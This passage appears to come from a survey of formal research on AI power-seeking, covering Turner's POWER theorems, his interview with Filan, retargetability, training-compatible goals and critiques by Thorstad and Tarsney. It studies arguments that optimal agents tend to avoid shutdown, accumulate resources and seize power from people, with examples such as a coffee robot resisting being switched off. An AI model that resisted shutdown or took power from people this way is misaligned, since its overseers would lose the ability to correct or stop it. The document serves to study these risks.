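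These results are for average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

### When power is a detour

The claim that an optimal agent seeks power is not true by definition, and an appendix to the paper gives a counterexample. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random goals.

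The same numbers arise with three places, A, B and C, where an agent can stay as long as it likes. From the start it can go to A or B. From A it can move on to B, and from B to C, but it can never go back. A gives access to all three places, and the highest of three random rewards averages 3/4, while B gives access to two, for an average of 2/3. But the agent should go to A first only if A is the best place, which is true for a third of goals. If it prefers B or C, visiting A wastes a step. A very farsighted agent loses almost nothing by the delay, which is why A has more POWER, but an optimal policy still avoids that small loss by going straight to B.

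Turner gave Filan a more vivid version, in which you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and can spend a moment on an upgrade that lets you reach that spot too. The upgrade gives you slightly more power, but for almost every destination it's better to leave immediately.

This problem doesn't arise at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of endings. If one set includes a copy of the other, the action with more endings tends to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown is the obvious example, since a machine that has been switched off for good can't reach the other endings later.

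### What counts as a state

Filan found a problem with the Pac-Man example. The argument for survival depends on there being many different final screens. If every game has to end on the same screen, which shows only "game over", every policy has the same average reward in the long run, and an average-optimal agent has no reason to prefer surviving.

Turner agreed. The paper assumes that the last screen also shows the final layout of the board, and the result does not hold without that assumption. He said he had been tempted to adjust the example so that the agent still stayed alive, but that this is how instrumental convergence works in this setting. Filan suggested that such farsighted agents were then a bad model of what smart agents would do, and Turner agreed. He would instead look at agents that care a lot about the future but still discount it a little, and check whether Proposition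 6.9 or a similar argument applied to them.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the environment determines the MDP once designers have decided how an agent receives its observations and sends out its actions. He is answering the objection that the theorems depend on how somebody chooses to draw the states, which arises because the wording on a screen can decide whether agents tend to survive. For example, if death by the red ghost were counted as five googolplex different states, most goals would favour dying. But counting it that way makes a factual claim about the agent, that its reward function could tell all those states apart. The claim is false for a real Pac-Man agent. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

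This makes the result objective for any given agent, but designers still choose the encoding. In a thought experiment, Thorstad uses that freedom to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most goals. Thorstad argues that either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. In the second case, we can also learn little about ordinary shutdown by counting states.

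The number of states doesn't determine what is optimal for a particular goal. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee gives every state in Dreamland a value of 0, however many there are. It may also give 0 to most of the states that survival keeps available, but it has a reason to avoid shutdown because one of them contains the coffee. The theorems describe what is typical among goals that can value every state separately, and designers rarely write goals like that.

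Another objection, which Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, involves a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. No action then leaves more states within reach than any other, and POWER is the same everywhere. Turner told Filan that he had reached a matching result. There is no instrumental convergence if the environment is deterministic and goals can depend on the whole history of an agent's actions and observations, but instrumental convergence is very strong if goals depend only on the observations.

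For example, suppose an agent presses a button three times, choosing left or right each time. If it presses left first, the screen goes dark for good. If it presses right first, the screen shows each later press. Suppose also that a goal gives each possible outcome a different value.

| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after left | Outcomes after right | Share of variants that favour right |
|---|---|---|---|
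| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The whole sequence of presses and screens | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With twenty later presses instead of two, the right button can lead to more than a million sequences of screens, but still to only two final screens. If the sequences also include the agent's own presses, the agent can produce just as many with the screen off as with it on. Turner concluded that the tendency to seek power comes from caring about outcomes, meaning the states or observations that actions lead to.

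*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises power and instrumental convergence in a similar way, but uses finite decision trees instead of discounted rewards for states. In these trees, a goal can assign any value to each final outcome.

### What optimality hides

The theorems assume a finite MDP, an agent that sees the complete state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to carry over, but wrote that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach to agents that are not optimal.

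Defining POWER in terms of optimal policies also gives some odd results about who has power. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so you count as able to win even though you have no idea which ticket it is. An appendix addresses this by replacing the optimal policy in the definition with the best policy the agent knows.

In the appendix's example, an agent can turn left or right. On the left, half of its possible actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, there are three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomical number. Turning right gives more POWER by the original definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more control on the left. With uniform random rewards, its POWER at the starting state is 1/2 while it knows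 nothing and acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 if it ever learns to reach all five.

Filan raised a related puzzle about an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. In the classic story, it seizes computers to do so. But the optimal policy is just to write down the correct digits, which takes no calculation or extra computers, so assuming optimality removes the reason to gather resources. Turner thought optimality was only partly to blame. He thought the larger gap was that the formalism cannot represent an agent reasoning about its own thinking and realising that more computers would let it think better. The paper therefore only conjectures that farsighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment.

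## 2021 to 2026: what the theorems imply about real AI systems

Turner wanted to use the theorems to explain why a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy for what people care about becomes a bad guide once someone optimises it. Turner told Filan that the law predicts some loss, but not one so bad that everyone dies. He thought power-seeking was a big part of the explanation. If control over the world helps with most goals, an agent whose goal is a little wrong has much the same reason to take control as one whose goal is completely wrong.

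Filan asked why the goal he wants an AI to have would be an exception to the tendency to seek power. Turner said it might not be, since a good goal could also lead an agent to gain power, as with a benevolent dictator. Power-seeking is bad news, in his view, because few of the goals that lead to it would have the agent use its power to benefit people. His belief that very few objectives are safe to maximise goes further than his theorems. The theorems are about how many goals favour keeping control, and he had just agreed that some of those goals are harmless.

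He also said that the paper alone shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk", because it assumes optimal policies and an agent that sees everything. Most people in AI alignment already believed its conclusion, and he knew of only a handful who had changed their minds significantly. Some had become suspicious of his model because it allowed exceptions. He valued formal arguments because people could see which step to break.

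Turner was less cautious the following June, when he wrote in the abstract of his thesis that since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" (Turner 2022). This converts a count of possible goals into a probability, and most of the later debate is about whether that step is justified.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Turner most wanted to remove the step where an agent chooses actions by their outcomes. He liked an alternative that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written about, in which people rate possible actions, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Such an approval-directed agent doesn't search through possible futures for the best one, so the theorems about outcomes give no direct reason to expect it to seek power.

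Filan doubted that this was different, because people approve of actions largely for what they lead to. If the rating of each action were its Q-value for the person's goal, the agent would follow the optimal policy for that goal, including any power-seeking.

Turner replied that real ratings would differ from Q-values. People wouldn't recognise many power-seeking plans as good ones, and they also have human values, so they wouldn't rate the steps of those plans highly. He accepted that the agent might still end up with a disproportionate amount of power, because it can consider more actions than a person can, and he said he had not made a full case. His reply relies partly on raters failing to foresee consequences, so Filan's objection gets stronger as their foresight improves and their ratings get closer to Q-values.

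At the end of the interview, Turner considered, without Filan asking, how sceptics like LeCun could turn out to be right. He imagined general-purpose agents that learn by working together on many tasks and acquire a strong drive to cooperate. Their goals might also stay narrow, so that they respond to situations much like a thermostat, without trying to optimise the whole world. Turner didn't find this very convincing, but he preferred it to the argument that machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved.

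### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every case where it favours A into a case where it favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many variants of the settings favour B as favour A.

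Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and these endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Suppose also that he picks each ending with probability proportional to its utility.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
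| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Death is the more likely result in two of the six variants, and survival in the other four. For each variant that favours death, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives one that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. Even an agent that always chose the worst ending would die in only two of the six cases. The tendency towards survival requires only that the agent's choice changes when the utilities are swapped. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its utilities are isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

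It also matters whether the settings describe actions or outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If an agent gives each move its own value and picks the highest, it dies in four-fifths of the variants. If it values the screens it could see later, it climbs down in most variants, because survival leads to far more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice. This supports Turner's interest in approval-directed agents, provided the approval is actually for actions and not their outcomes.

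Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. DQN, an early method for training neural networks to play Atari games, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere doesn't affect what it does. Go-Explore, a later method that solved the game, explores enough that such changes do affect what it does. By the same reasoning, the agents of 2022 were safe because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, a limit that more capable agents would not have.

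Applying the theorem to a trained system still requires assuming that the system has internal goals about outcomes and that changing the training rewards would change those goals. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation. Like the earlier theorems, this one also counts possible settings, although designers don't choose settings at random.

### The goals that training produces

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the counting argument still works for goals that fit an agent's training. They defined the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach it might have the goal of getting the coin or of getting to the end.

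Suppose the agent enters a state it never saw in training, where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. Training never tested the rewards for these states, so swapping those rewards between states gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can move straight to a state and stay there, that state is worth ten times its reward. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large, and in that case swapping the two rewards makes the agent avoid shutdown. If the agent can return often enough to n different states, the theorem implies that, leaving ties aside, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals, or at least 90% of them when n is nine.

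The model makes survival especially attractive. In the 2021 paper, an agent that has shut down collects the reward for that state forever. Krakovna and Kramar also rule out negative rewards, so their agent never has a negative reward to avoid by shutting down. They list this as an assumption to relax, along with the assumption that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training.

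The crucial assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, so the agent learns nothing about how to value unfamiliar states. CoinRun suggests otherwise. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal but applied it consistently in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem proves that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out resistance to shutdown, but how likely resistance is depends on how trained systems generalise.

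By then, Turner had come to doubt that reward functions describe the goals of trained systems at all. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward changes a neural network during training, and so affects its later behaviour, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward. The optimal policy for that reward may therefore be a poor guide to what the network will do.

A critic had told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. If evolution had found the optimal policy for human reproduction, people would probably be born knowing a huge amount, but this doesn't help predict how real people behave. Turner disagreed at the time but later called that a serious error that had made his work much less useful, and he added disclaimers to the 2021 paper. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that choose according to outcomes they care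 about, such as how many diamonds exist.

In a 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, Turner wrote that he should have stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much sooner. He was proud of having made instrumental convergence something people could prove, but he thought he had stayed with well-defined problems because proving theorems felt good. He couldn't imagine anyone saying later that alignment would have failed without his work on power. Another researcher disagreed, arguing that this work might help people design systems without incentives to seek power, and had also found the power-seeking paper more useful than Omohundro's essay for explaining the problem to machine-learning researchers. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about technical alignment and saw misuse of AI as the larger danger.

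### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk runs together three claims about power:

- It would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue it.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few commit robbery to get it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. The case for existential risk depends on the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, which is much harder to establish than the claim that power is useful.

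Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment isn't enough to cause a catastrophe either. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. A catastrophe would require an AI that put far too little weight on human disempowerment, or that valued something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that simple agents learn wrong goals. One agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer and smaller.

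For example, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer about an imaginary plan doesn't show what it would do as an agent with real opportunities.

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems address the wrong step. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, but their claim about accumulating resources is only a conjecture. Thorstad thinks resistance to shutdown matters mainly once an AI is already trying to disempower people, because it explains why they couldn't switch the AI off but not why it would try to disempower them. In the theorems, power is only the ability to achieve goals, which an agent might want for a goal such as saving the whales. He also cites the philosopher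 Dmitri Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering people could reduce those options, for instance by leaving an agent fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that AI would cause a catastrophe. But resistance to shutdown can be a problem even if an AI has no wider ambitions. A robot that won't let its owners switch it off because it hasn't fetched the coffee is already in conflict with them. The theorems don't show how much harm the robot would do to avoid being switched off.

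The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited form of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He imagines an agent with a random utility function, assuming that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures the agent's power by the lotteries, or sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes, that it can choose. The agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose that option and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

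Real choices usually open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of options can always predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes and two options, a shield and a boost. The shield lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each.

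| Agent's goal | Chance of success with the shield | Chance of success with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 80% |
| Get one good outcome | 50% | 60% |

Nobody can tell which option the agent is more likely to take without knowing something about its goals. Thorstad's bank robbery example has the same structure. Robbing the bank would give him more money, but it would rule out every future in which he hadn't robbed anyone. Neither choice offers all the lotteries that the other does, so Tarsney's theorems don't predict a robbery, and the two philosophers disagree less than they first seem to.

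Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to an AI's behavior when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that power unless they already had very good prospects without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. In a world like today's, even the most powerful people are nowhere near absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. If AI systems remain in such a world, he thinks the theory may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

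An AI might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so there may still be an overall tendency to seek it. Developers do know something about an AI's goals, because they choose how to train it. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, so his argument leaves open the same question about training as Krakovna and Kramar's.

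### Does an AI's power come at people's expense?

An agent can gain power in Turner's or Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they would defer to any one of them who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person could be sure of getting their way only if the others couldn't prevent it.

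Turner had supervised work by Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. They measured a player's power by the best payoff that player could get against the others' actual strategies. In chess, for example, the payoffs always add up to 1 if a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If two bad players each use a strategy the other could beat, each has a power of 1, so their combined power is 2.

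Combined power is never less than 1 here, because each player's best possible result is at least as good as their actual result. It equals 1 at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. As the players improve and approach equilibrium, combined power falls toward 1.

Filan found it strange that everyone could be powerful as long as everyone played badly. He also thought the result didn't capture why many people aren't worried about AI. In his example, he invents the computer and sells some to Turner, and both can then do more than before without either becoming worse at anything. Turner had no formal result for games in which the total can grow. He still expected an AI to gain power largely by taking it from people, because so many people already compete for it. If there were an easy way to become president within a week, he argued, somebody would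 probably have used it. This argument is plausible for political office, but less so for new technology, which was Filan's example.

Turner also cited *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent can move resources between regions, so even if it doesn't care what happens in one, it can use that region's resources elsewhere. Turner concluded that an AI with goals across the whole universe might share with people for a while, but would eventually do better by not sharing. Tarsney points out that the model relies on particular rules for how regions change and how resources produce more resources. The conclusion also wouldn't apply to the narrow goals in Turner's best case for the sceptics.

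Filan suggested that there might be periods of both kinds. People and AI systems could both gain power from inventions such as vaccines until neither could gain more except at the other's expense. Then they would fight over how to divide it. Turner thought the fighting could also start earlier if there were many powerful AI systems. Each might prefer a plan that benefited everyone, but seize power destructively because it didn't trust the others to follow the plan.
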